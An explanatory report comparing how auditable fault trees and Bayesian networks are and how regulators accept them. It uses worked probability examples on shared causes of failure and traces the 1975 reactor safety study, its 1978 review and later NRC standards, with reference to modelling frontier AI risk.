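# Auditability and regulatory acceptance of Bayesian networks compared with fault trees

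## Fault trees, Bayesian networks and what it means to audit a risk model

Fault trees and Bayesian networks are diagrams for working out how likely an accident is from the likelihood of its causes. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the fault tree in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, and it later spread to nuclear power, aviation and many other industries. Bayesian networks came out of artificial intelligence research in the 1980s, and safety engineers adopted them afterwards. Engineers now use both in probabilistic risk assessment, the quantitative study of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

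Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have begun to face demands for such studies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk. The choice depends partly on how easily outsiders can check the model, since they will have to decide whether to believe the result. Regulators have long accepted fault trees. A common explanation is that a reviewer can read a tree, whereas the assumptions in a large Bayesian network are hidden.

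### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and works down through its causes to basic events, which are failures simple enough to be given a probability directly. Logic gates connect each event to its causes. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs.

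*Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, uses a small computer as its example. The computer has one bus (the channel that connects its parts), two processors, and three memory units, and it can run with one memory unit failed. The bus sits under an OR gate because its failure alone stops the machine. The processors sit under an AND gate because either can do the work. An analyst can use such a tree to derive the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event, here the computer's failure. While the computer is in use, failure of the bus is enough, and so is failure of any two memory units. Failure of all three memory units also stops the machine, but that combination is not minimal because two failures are enough. A cut set with very few events indicates a weak spot in the design.

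The arithmetic is short when the inputs are independent. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities, so three basic events with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.012. If an OR gate then combines that result with another event of probability 0.1, the output is 1 − (0.988 × 0.9) = 0.1108. If the inputs are not independent, the result can be badly wrong. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1, where multiplication gives 0.01 instead of the correct 0.1.

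### Event sequence diagrams

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, while an event sequence diagram, like an event tree, works forwards from an initiating event through a series of branches to an accident or a safe outcome. Analysts often use the two directions together. *Quantifying Risk in Commercial Aviation with Fault Trees and Event Sequence Diagrams* (Dillon-Merrill, Bier and colleagues, 2014) does so in a model of US commercial aviation. One of its diagrams begins with an aircraft taking off with ice on its wings or tail, and later branches on whether the crew keeps control. Each of these events has its own fault tree. For the icy take-off, an AND gate joins icing conditions to a failure to deal with the ice, and an OR gate below it joins flight crew errors, ground crew errors and communication breakdowns.

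Probabilities on the later branches are conditional. For example, the aviation team counts loss of control per take-off with contaminated surfaces, not across all take-offs. In *Generalising Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks*, Bearfield and Marsh report seeing inexperienced users who did not know that the branch probabilities in an event tree were conditional.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow runs from a "parent" to a "child", usually from cause to effect. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probabilities of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents needs only one set of probabilities. A missing arrow between two variables represents an assumption of conditional independence, meaning that once certain other variables are known, learning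 the state of one of the two does not change the probabilities of the other.

Those claims allow a simple product to stand for the whole model. In the form that Kabir and Papadopoulos (2019) give in *Applications of Bayesian Networks and Petri Nets*, the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every possible combination of states, is

Pr(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = Pr(X₁ | parents of X₁) × Pr(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × Pr(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

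Software can then calculate the probability of any variable given any observation, working forwards from causes to effects or backwards from an accident to its likely causes.

Every fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network. Portinale and Bobbio (1999) translate each basic event into a variable without parents, and each gate into a variable whose table contains only zeros and ones. For a two-input AND gate, the table has a 1 in the row where both inputs fail and a 0 in the other three. They tried this on an industrial controller with three redundant channels. The probability of system failure after 400,000 hours was about 22% according to the tree. With the network, they could also assume that the system had failed and calculate what had probably broken. Under that assumption, the probability that a given processor was faulty rose from about 18% to 38%. Unlike a fault tree, a network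 can also have table entries between zero and one, variables with more than two states, and arrows between components that a tree would treat as independent.

### Two safeguards and a shared cause

Suppose an attacker can misuse an AI system to cause some harm only if two safeguards fail, and each fails with probability 0.1. The fault tree has an AND gate and two basic events. If the failures are independent, the harm has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

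We now add a common cause, a single condition that makes both safeguards more likely to fail together. The condition, C, is that the attacker uses a technique the developer has not seen, and it has probability 0.1. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.55 when C is present and 0.05 when it is absent. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, since 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1, but the chance that both fail changes.

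| Unseen technique (C) | Probability | Both safeguards fail in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.1 | 0.55² = 0.3025 | 0.03025 |
| Absent | 0.9 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.00225 |
| Total | | | 0.0325 |

The harm is more than three times as likely as the simple tree implies. Testing each safeguard separately would not expose the error, because each fails 10% of the time in both versions. The versions differ only in how often the safeguards fail together. Once one has failed, the other fails 32.5% of the time, instead of the 10% that the simple tree assumes.

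In the network, arrows run from C to each safeguard and from each safeguard to the harm. There is no arrow between the safeguards, which means the model treats C as the only thing linking them. A fault tree can hold the same information. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe the usual method of adding the common cause as a basic event and joining it through OR gates to the failures it affects. Here C does not guarantee a failure, so the tree also needs an event for the new technique working against each safeguard, with a probability of about 0.526 if C occurs. Each safeguard then fails either through an ordinary fault, with probability 0.05, or because C occurs and the technique works against it. This tree also gives 0.0325.

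So the two methods agree once somebody has thought of C, but neither can identify it for them. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that no automatic method can find common causes from the tree alone, because they lie outside it, and that the expert search for them is "quite informal". This matters for AI because, according to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, although that assumption is seldom warranted. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

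### Four things a reviewer may want

"Auditable" can mean several things, and the example helps to pull them apart.

A reviewer may want to see which causes the model includes and how they combine. In the simple two-safeguard tree, anyone can see that the harm occurs only if both safeguards fail.

The diagram does not show where the 0.1 came from. To trace each number, a reviewer needs a provenance record of who supplied it, when, and on what evidence. The 0.55 in the network would look the same in the table whether it came from a test in which hired attackers tried new techniques or from one person's guess. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a system of this kind to track the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for those assumptions, and how much confidence they deserve.

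A third aim is to reproduce the result through requantification, in which someone other than the model's authors recalculates the model. This takes a minute for a model with two safeguards, but a model with thousands of parts requires the complete model file and suitable software.

To judge whether the model is true, the reviewer still has to ask whether C exists, how often it occurs and what else might link the safeguards. The answers have to come from outside the model, for example from attacking both safeguards at once with unfamiliar techniques. Jackson and colleagues argue that models of catastrophic AI risks are fundamentally hard to test because the outcomes that would test them have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent those outcomes.

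A model can do well on some of these and badly on others. The tree that gives 0.01 is easy to read, anybody can reproduce it, and its two inputs may rest on careful measurements, but if C is real, its result is wrong by a factor of three. The network that gives 0.0325 may be closer to the truth even if it rests on a guess that nobody can trace.

The distinction also explains some apparently conflicting statements, since an assumption can be easy to see and still very hard to test. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write that Bayesian networks make a risk model's assumptions "transparent and auditable", nearly the opposite of the common complaint. They also warn that the arrangement of arrows is itself a strong assumption and hard to validate fully.

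### Permitting, relying and requiring

"Accepted by regulators" can mean that a regulator permits a method, relies on it or requires it. A regulator permits a method when it lets companies submit work that uses it. It relies on the method when the results help it decide something, such as whether a plant may operate. It requires the method when a company would break the rules by using another one.

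Much of the acceptance that Ruijters and Stoelinga list for fault trees only permits their use. European Union law requires manufacturers to determine and document the risks of their machines, and fault trees are one technique they may use. The US Department of Labor has accepted fault trees for assessing workplace risks. A 1998 Federal Aviation Administration policy requires formal risk management for high-consequence decisions, and the agency's handbook lists fault trees among other tools. The European and aviation rules require manufacturers or officials to assess or manage risk but leave the choice of method open. Such permission is weak evidence that regulators find fault trees especially easy to read, since the same rules might allow a Bayesian network.

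AI rules currently have the same structure. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls for signatories to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods.

A regulator can also accept a risk model's diagram but reject its probabilities. Touzet and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in which engineers use fault and event trees to map the routes to catastrophic failure but attach no likelihoods to them. The programme excludes probabilistic risk assessments from certification because it considers them unverifiable, an objection that applies however easy the tree is to read.

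### The argument for fault trees, and what would count against it

The best argument for fault trees is that they make mistakes easier to find. An engineer can check a gate without any probability theory, by asking whether the system fails if these two things fail. The minimal cut sets reduce the whole tree to a list of failure combinations that a specialist can compare with experience. Portinale and Bobbio's controller had 59 of them, one consisting of a single component and the rest of pairs. Each probability belongs to one basic event, for which failure records may exist. The assumption that basic events are independent is often false, but a competent reviewer knows to check it.

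In a Bayesian network, by contrast, an arrow shows only that one variable may affect another. The probability tables specify how strong the effect is and in which direction it goes. The network may also lack a list of cut sets, since Portinale and Bobbio concede that the idea no longer makes sense once the gates become uncertain. On this view, a network may be less suitable for regulation than a fault tree even if it describes the world more accurately, because reviewers are more likely to miss its errors.

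Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, attribute the popularity of fault trees partly to their being easy to interpret and useful for communication between people of different backgrounds. This describes a reputation, and a trial in which reviewers looked for planted errors in both kinds of model would be better evidence. The aviation model comes closer to a test. It has 35 event sequence diagrams and 4,552 nodes, yet specialists in airport operations, air traffic control and flight operations were able to review it scenario by scenario. Most of their suggestions were about things missing from the model. However, the model did not yet capture many of the dependencies between events. For example, a landing-gear fault can force a crew to abandon a take-off and also weaken the braking they need to stop.

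Bearfield and Marsh's railway study suggests why dependencies might be the harder part. They redrew an event tree for train derailments as a Bayesian network and found that the tree showed more clearly which combinations of events led to which accident, while the network showed more clearly which events affected the probability of others. When they added influences such as track curvature and speed, the analyst who had built the original tree re-examined some of its probabilities. This was one case, reported by people who favoured using both notations, but it goes against the idea that trees are simply easier to read.

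Other findings would weaken the argument more. If reviewers did equally well with a tree and a network that contain the same information, the trouble would lie in what analysts add to networks, not in the notation. The argument would also be weaker if acceptance followed familiarity. From 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) taught a course in system safety and reliability to more than 200 of its staff and contractors, and it turned the material into a fault tree handbook. A regulator that had trained its people in Bayesian networks might find those readable too. The most important evidence is the regulators' reasons for any rejection of a network. The argument is much stronger if reviewers could not follow the networks, but not if regulators objected to missing data or untraceable expert judgements, because a fault tree built on the same inputs would have met the same objection.

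## Where each method puts its assumptions

The first argument for fault trees is that an AND or OR gate adds no numbers to those of the basic events, while a single conditional probability table in a Bayesian network can add hundreds.

### Gates and probability tables

A yes/no variable with n yes/no parents has a table of 2ⁿ rows. Each row needs one number, because the probability of "no" follows from the probability of "yes". Variables with more states need more numbers per row. A three-state variable needs two, because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

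| Variable | Parents | Rows | Numbers to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 2 yes/no | 4 | 4 |
| Yes/no | 5 yes/no | 32 | 32 |
| Yes/no | 10 yes/no | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Six states | 2 with six states | 36 | 180 |
| Three states | 5 with three states | 243 | 486 |

The six-state case comes from offshore oil and gas. Røed, Mosleh and colleagues (2009), in *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method*, give the example of a maintenance crew's attention to safety, which depends on the crew's competence and on management's attention to safety. Each variable has six grades, so the table has 216 entries, of which 180 are free. Historical data are usually scarce or irrelevant for such questions. Røed and colleagues consider it unmanageable for experts to assign every probability directly, even in rather small networks, and propose a formula that fills the table from a few judgements.

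A reviewer of a 32-row conditional probability table has to check whether each number is plausible and whether the rows are consistent with each other. An extra adverse condition, for example, should not normally make failure less likely. For a fault tree gate, the reviewer only has to check whether the logic is right. But a five-input AND gate is also a 32-row table, with a single 1 and 31 zeros, and the analyst who draws it has assumed that the outcome is certain in every row.

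That assumption can be wrong. In the industrial controller that Portinale and Bobbio studied, the system stops if both power supplies fail. They then suppose that a third supply, shared with other systems, is available 30% of the time. The system now stops in only 70% of the cases where the first two supplies fail, and a plain gate cannot represent that probability.

### Missing arrows

A reviewer can at least see that a large table is there. The assumption behind a missing arrow leaves no mark on the page.

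D-separation is the rule for working out which variables a network treats as independent. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The model treats two variables as independent if every path between them is closed. If a path is open, learning about the variable at one end can change the probabilities at the other.

The two-safeguard network has two paths between the safeguards. One runs through the unseen technique, C, a common cause, and stays open until somebody learns whether C is present. (A path from a cause through an intermediate step to an effect also closes once the intermediate step is known.) The other runs through the harm, a common effect, and stays closed until somebody learns whether the harm occurred. For example, if no harm occurred and the first safeguard failed, the second must have held.

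Suppose C is not the only link between the safeguards, and the second always fails when the first does. The chance that both fail is then 0.55 with C and 0.05 without it, so the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1, compared with the network's 0.0325. Omitting the arrow between the safeguards can therefore cause another threefold error, even if every number in the tables is correct.

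Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with causal graphs, which use the same arrows without the probability tables. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health studies and could obtain graphs for 144. The median graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables allow 66 arrows, so a graph of that size leaves out 37. They argue that leaving an arrow out is the stronger assumption, because an arrow allows an effect of any size while a missing arrow means there is none. They recommend including arrows by default and justifying omissions. Eight of the 144 studies cited evidence for their arrows, and none of the 234 reported testing a graph against its data.

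Some Bayesian networks lack arrows because of how they were built rather than how the events are related. When Bearfield and Marsh turned their derailment event tree into a network, only one of the 21 possible arrows among the seven events remained, from the carriages falling over to the train hitting a structure. Some of the others were absent because the event tree did not branch at those points, and the conversion filled the gaps with values that made the events independent. This does not affect the accident probabilities, but Bearfield and Marsh warn that it may leave out real causal relationships, which would matter if someone used the network for another calculation. A reviewer could not tell from the diagram which arrows were missing for this reason and which were left out because the modellers judged the events to be independent.

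Independence assumptions are also easier to overlook in a network. In a fault tree, independence applies to all the basic events, but a network has arrows between only some variables, which can give the impression that somebody considered every pair.

### What a fault tree leaves out

Fault trees also have unmarked assumptions, including independence. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) calls this an "intrinsic feature" of fault trees, with an exception for a basic event that appears in several places. Shachter and Bertrand (2013), in *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams*, say this rigidity makes trees quick to calculate, but consider the standard tree too restrictive for most problems.

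The assumption that components fail independently matters most when a design relies on backups. In an example from Jimenez-Roa and colleagues, the top event has a probability of about one in a million, almost all of it from two components that must both fail. If each fails with probability 0.001, multiplying the two probabilities gives that figure. But if 1% of the first component's failures also disabled the second, the result would be at least ten times higher.

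Fault trees also assume that each event either occurs or does not. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) uses the example of a rubber O-ring that fails when the temperature falls below a critical value. The tree records only whether the temperature is below that value, whereas a Bayesian network could have several temperature bands with a different chance of failure in each. Portinale and Bobbio point out that a tree also needs a non-standard gate when a component can fail in two incompatible ways, such as an electrical part that sticks open or short-circuits, to rule out both happening at once.

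A third problem is missing scenarios. A tree includes only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, as the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* acknowledges. A diamond marks an event that the analyst chose not to develop further, but other omissions are not marked. NASA describes analysts who tacitly assume that every component stays within its design conditions, and says that many trees have inadvertently left out whole categories of fault. Networks can leave out scenarios too. A "leak" probability partly addresses this by allowing a small chance that the accident happens with none of the listed causes present, but someone still has to choose the number.

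The hardest assumption to spot is a dependence built into a basic event's value. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* models a safety system with redundant channels and treats the failure of all channels together as a separate basic event. Repairing any one channel ends that event, so its repair rate must be the single-channel rate multiplied by the number of channels. This also assumes that maintenance crews are always available. The diagram shows only an ordinary basic event with a higher repair rate.

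The derailment study has a similar example, although in an event tree. The original tree gave a derailed train a 0.29 chance of staying clear of the neighbouring tracks. That figure applied to sharply curved track and speeds above 15 mph. For straight track at the same speeds, the analyst's estimate was 0.75. The tree did not state these conditions, so someone who reused the 0.29 for straight track would have had no warning that it did not apply.

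### Putting a shared cause into a tree

A tree can state such dependence explicitly, as the second tree for the two safeguards does. The probability x that the new technique works against a safeguard has to raise that safeguard's chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.55 when C occurs:

0.05 + 0.95x = 0.55, which gives x = 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526.

The tree has four minimal cut sets.

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
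|---|---|
| Ordinary faults in both safeguards | 0.0025 |
| C occurs, and the technique works against both | 0.0277 |
| C occurs, the technique works against the first, and the second has an ordinary fault | 0.0026 |
| C occurs, the technique works against the second, and the first has an ordinary fault | 0.0026 |

These add up to about 0.035, which is slightly too high because more than one can occur in the same attack. The exact answer is 0.0325, the same as in the network. Each model needs five inputs.

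Each safeguard in this tree still fails 10% of the time overall, so an analyst who works upwards gate by gate and multiplies at the top will get 0.01 again. That result is wrong because multiplying these probabilities treats the failures as independent, even though the tree includes their shared cause.

This happens in published work. Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova (2017), in *Fault Trees and Belief Networks in Risk Modelling*, use a sample tree with four basic events. The top event occurs if event 1 occurs or if two intermediate events both occur. One of these needs event 2 or 3, and the other needs event 3 or 4. The paper multiplies their probabilities, 0.05 and 0.04, and arrives at 0.02 for the top event. But event 3 causes both intermediate events, and it has a probability of 0.03, so the top event cannot be less likely than that. The correct figure is about 0.05, which is also what the paper's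 own network version would give. A list of minimal cut sets would have exposed the mistake, because event 3 would appear on it alone. (The network has a harmless slip of its own. Its table for the top event has nine rows for eight combinations, since one appears twice.)

Advocates of Bayesian networks sometimes understate what fault trees can do. A fault tree can model a power supply whose over-voltage sometimes damages a processor, though Portinale and Bobbio write that it cannot. The analyst adds a basic event for the damage, with their probability of 0.667, and joins it to the over-voltage with an AND gate. When both supplies are in over-voltage, the tree gives 1 − (0.333 × 0.333) = 0.889, the same as their network. NASA's handbook has a standard symbol for a cause that produces its effect only part of the time, and another arrangement for cases where one failure changes the likelihood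 of the next.

Fault tree notation can represent dependence between events, but nothing in it prompts the analyst to look for it. A simple tree with two basic events looks finished even if those events are dependent. The prompt has to come from elsewhere, such as NASA's instruction to break an event down further if the analyst cannot show that it is independent of the others, for example because components share a power source.

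### The hydrogen refuelling station

Some risk analysts consider Bayesian networks easier to read than fault trees, contrary to the usual view. *Risk modelling of a hydrogen refuelling station using Bayesian network* (Haugom and Friis-Hansen, 2010) compares a Bayesian network model of a refuelling station with a detailed conventional analysis of the same station, focusing particularly on transparency. The risk consultancy DNV had carried out the conventional analysis for the HyApproval project. Fault trees and event trees had been the most common tools in hydrogen risk analysis for decades, but Haugom and Friis-Hansen write that outsiders often find it hard to verify the probabilistic modelling in traditional analyses. They see an advantage in a network because it explicitly shows which variables depend on which.

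In *QRA Including Utility for Decision Support of H2 Infrastructure Licensing*, Pasman and Rogers (2019) make a related argument about permits for hydrogen stations and transport. Opponents of a project commonly complain that its risk assessment lacks transparency. Pasman and Rogers call their network transparent because a user can easily display any intermediate result, such as the area a fire would affect.

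These are reasons to doubt that conventional analyses are easy to check as a whole. They are weaker evidence about fault trees, since a conventional analysis also includes models of leaks, fires and explosions, and any of these may be the part that outsiders cannot follow. Displaying intermediate results also lets a user see how an assumption affects each later step, but not whether the assumption is right. Pasman and Rogers assume that escaping compressed hydrogen ignites immediately in 80% of catastrophic leaks and 60% of smaller ones, and say there is very little hard evidence from hydrogen incidents.

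### Cut sets and the size of the model

One argument for fault trees is that an engineer can check the list of minimal cut sets without any probability theory. For Portinale and Bobbio's controller, which has 18 components, the engineer would go through 59 lines and then ask whether any combination of failures is missing.

An engineer can still check the list of cut sets when the fault tree includes some uncertainty. For the spare power supply, an analyst can add a basic event, "spare unavailable", with probability 0.7. The cut set then consists of the two failed supplies and the unavailable spare. In principle, an analyst can convert any yes/no table this way, using NOT gates and one extra basic event for each row. But a 32-row table then needs 32 extra basic events, and the tree is no simpler than the network.

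The list also grows quickly. If an accident requires three subsystems to fail, and each can fail from any one of 20 causes, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 minimal cut sets. No engineer will read them all, and software often discards the least likely ones. A reviewer can still examine a large tree branch by branch, but that is a poor way to find a cause shared between distant branches.

The size of each table in a Bayesian network depends on how many parents the variable has, so a large network can remain readable if each variable has only two or three yes/no parents. But the number of missing arrows grows with the whole diagram. A network of fifty variables can have up to 1,225 arrows, so one with 100 arrows leaves out 1,125, far too many to justify one at a time. Even when just counting variables and arrows, Tennant and colleagues made mistakes on the first attempt in 56 of their 144 graphs.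 They made mistakes more often in larger graphs, though these also have more to miscount. Røed and colleagues suggest drawing the network as a wheel, with the basic events on the rim and the influences inside, which may help a reader see which influences affect several events.

Both advantages can fade in a model with only three safeguards that must all fail and five shared causes that can each affect any of them. A tree built like the one above has 216 minimal cut sets, and each safeguard in the network has a table of 32 rows. The tree needs only 23 numbers, compared with 101 for the network, because it assumes that the causes never reinforce each other. If an unfamiliar technique works only with help from an insider, the network's table already has a row for that combination, but somebody must think to add another basic event to the tree.

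## How fault trees became reviewable: the 1975 reactor safety study and after

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (report WASH-1400) was the first fault-tree study big enough to test whether outsiders could review one. It estimated how likely a severe accident was at a US nuclear power plant and how much harm it would do. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated nuclear power before the NRC, directed more than 50 people for three years. Their event trees followed an accident from its first failure to a core melt or a safe shutdown, and their fault trees gave the probability that each safety system would fail along the way.

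Earlier attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster had not produced credible figures. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 proposal at the Hanford plutonium works to calculate it from chains of small malfunctions. General Electric, which ran the site, concluded after eight months that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. In the 1960s an AEC contractor put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The AEC thought these figures far too low, blamed the difficulty of estimating common causes, and decided not to publish the study they were meant for.

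WASH-1400 also had a political purpose. NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that some AEC officials wanted to use fault trees to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The executive summary stated very low accident probabilities more confidently than the data justified.

### The Lewis review

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall, who had held hearings on WASH-1400, asked the NRC to have an independent group write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method of combining fault trees and event trees was sound, and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could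 apply it well enough to show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience already implied.

The group could not say whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low. The analysts had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised the figure, and had treated common causes inadequately, which may have lowered it. The group was certain that the error bands, the ranges within which the true values were supposed to lie, were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

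Some industry analysts were more willing to give numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which Science Applications, Inc. wrote for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gave a best estimate that the study's average core-melt figure was 12 times too high and its error bands 13 times too narrow. EPRI had already published two more detailed reviews of the study. Outsiders with enough time and money could evidently form a view of the result, though EPRI's members had an interest in a lower figure.

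### Why reviewers could not follow the study

The Lewis group called WASH-1400 "inscrutable" and gave its reasons in a section on format. WASH-1400 was nearly a foot thick, with a main volume of about 150 pages, eleven appendices, no continuous page numbers and no index. Every member of the group had tried to look up how the study treated a particular subject, and had gone from the main report to one appendix after another without quite finding an answer. For common causes, one appendix referred readers to both the main report and a second appendix, without saying that both contained the same thirty pages on the subject.

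Lewis and colleagues thought a serious fellow specialist should be able to understand the basis of a figure, or repeat the calculation, without undue hardship. They did not complain that the fault tree gates were hard to read.

The reviewers found mistakes when they had access to the numbers. For example, WASH-1400 said that strontium-90 reaching a fairly small river through groundwater would stay well below the permitted concentration. The Lewis group used the study's own release figures and calculated a concentration ten times the limit.

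The group found two errors in the treatment of earthquakes. The WASH-1400 team had reasoned that an earthquake would melt the core only if at least two safety systems failed, but had left out a factor for the number of possible pairs. The team had also calculated the chance of a joint failure by what the group called the "incorrect square root method". This method multiplies the probability of joint failure if the failures are independent by the probability if they always happen together, then takes the square root. For the two safeguards in the earlier example, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1, which gives about 0.032. That happens to be close to the correct 0.0325, but the method would give the same answer even if the safeguards failed independently.

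The group was also unconvinced that the study had covered common causes completely. The analysts had considered them only in event trees already selected as likely enough to matter, but a common cause can make a sequence likely even if it had seemed negligible. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 showed the danger. The plant had broken the rules for keeping the cables of redundant safety systems apart so that one fire cannot disable them all. A fault tree drawn from the design documents would have treated those cables as separate. WASH-1400 did not identify fire as an important way for an accident to start.

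### A peer review without enough time or reviewers

The WASH-1400 team had sought outside comments on a draft in 1974, but reviewers had little time to examine so large a study before the final version. Few organisations had the resources to review it, and many of the people competent to do so worked in the reactor industry. The Lewis group found the team's replies often defensive. For instance, reviewers had repeatedly asked for the summary charts to say "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", because the charts left out later deaths from cancer, but the team had not responded.

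One reviewer told the Lewis group that a company critique had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final report. The group quoted this count as an illustration and did not endorse it. The breakdown also does not clearly add up, since it lists 14 deficiencies as adequately covered in an appendix and four as adequately revised elsewhere, which would leave 27. The count is better evidence of one critic's dissatisfaction than of the number of errors left in the report.

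In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against using the study's absolute risk figures uncritically. A senior official later recalled that this had a "chilling effect" on the staff. In March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down because of a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as significant contributors to risk. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment. This is evidence against the view that regulators accepted fault trees because they could read them, since WASH-1400 was no easier to read after the accident.

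The accident sequences have also held up. In a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said that the study had missed no important sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". If he was correct, reviewers in 1978 had no way to know it.

### Rules for drawing a tree

The NRC's training course produced a handbook, partly because the Lewis group had recommended that the agency use fault trees more widely. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) write that people at first regarded fault tree construction as an art, and that the rules developed over about 15 years. NASA's 2002 handbook describes the 1981 text as the leading technical source on the method.

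Under the first rule, the analyst writes in each box exactly what the fault is and when it occurs, such as "motor fails to start when power is applied", and makes the box bigger if the words do not fit. The analyst then asks whether a component failure could account for the fault. If so, an OR gate goes below it, and the analyst looks for three kinds of cause:

- the component fails under conditions it was designed for;
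- the component fails because conditions exceeded its design;
- the component works properly, but at the wrong time or place.

If a component failure could not account for the fault, the analyst looks for its immediate causes in the rest of the system.

Analysts have to trace causes one step at a time. Suppose a signal passes through either of two devices, B and C, to a third device, D, and on to E. The top event is "no signal to E". The correct next box is "no output from D", which has two causes, a fault inside D and a lack of input. An analyst who skips this step and writes "no input to D" leaves out the possibility that D itself fails. Analysts also may not connect one gate directly to another without describing the event between them. Under the "No Miracles" rule, they may not assume that a lucky, unexpected failure interrupts the accident.

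A reviewer can therefore check a box against the boxes immediately below it without reading the rest of the tree. Such checks would not have helped the Lewis group much, since its main difficulties were with text, data and statistics.

### Standards and organised peer review

The NRC had the successor to WASH-1400 reviewed before it was final. In April 1989 it published a draft study of severe accident risks at five plants, known as NUREG-1150. *Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report* came from a committee of experts from the United States, Germany and Sweden, which the agency formed that June to judge whether the study's methods, data, analysis and conclusions were adequate. The final study followed in 1990. The Lewis group had started work 21 months after the final version of WASH-1400. The 1989 committee reviewed only one study, and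 plant owners still needed rules for their own studies.

Those rules are now in two main documents. Engineering societies wrote the first, ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), which covers the frequency of core damage and of large, early releases of radioactive material. It specifies what a risk assessment must include but leaves the choice of method to the analyst. The second is the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200, first issued in 2004 and now in Revision 3, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). It describes one way for owners of conventional, water-cooled reactors to show that a risk assessment is good enough to support a regulatory decision. Much of the guide addresses complaints that the Lewis group made.

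| Problem in 1978 | What the NRC now expects |
|---|---|
| Reviewers could not trace or repeat calculations | Retrievable sources, intermediate as well as final results, and enough information to reproduce the results easily |
| Error bands were too narrow | A record of the sources of uncertainty and of each assumption with its justification, and tests of key assumptions both singly and in combination |
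| Common causes were poorly covered | Common-cause failures in the system models, and specific analyses of fires, floods and earthquakes |
| The plant might not match its design | Inspections on foot where the plant already exists, and updates when it changes |
| The study team brushed criticism aside | A record of each deficiency that peer reviewers find, how much it matters and how the owner resolved it |

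The guide also bars reviewers from assessing work that they or their immediate supervisors carried out or supervised. It requires them to have done the kind of analysis they are checking, not just reviewed it. Reviewers examine whether the analysts applied each method correctly, and compare the results with those for similar plants. A model can still meet a requirement if it has a few isolated slips, but not if it has a systematic omission.

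Revision 3 of the guide endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, which has since been superseded by editions in 2022 and 2024. The 2024 edition has only minor editorial differences from the 2022 one, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS). In 2025 the NRC was planning a revision of the guide that it expected to endorse the 2022 edition, according to its *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*. Revision 3 is the latest version in the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of guides last updated in August 2025. For non-light-water reactors, the agency issued a revised trial guide in August 2026, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026).

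The standard also excludes sabotage and terrorism, so the nuclear industry's practice is of limited help with deliberate attacks, which are a large part of what AI risk modellers worry about.

Following the guide is voluntary, but NRC regulations require plant owners with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, to produce a probabilistic risk assessment and upgrade it every four years. At other plants, the NRC relies on such assessments in many decisions.

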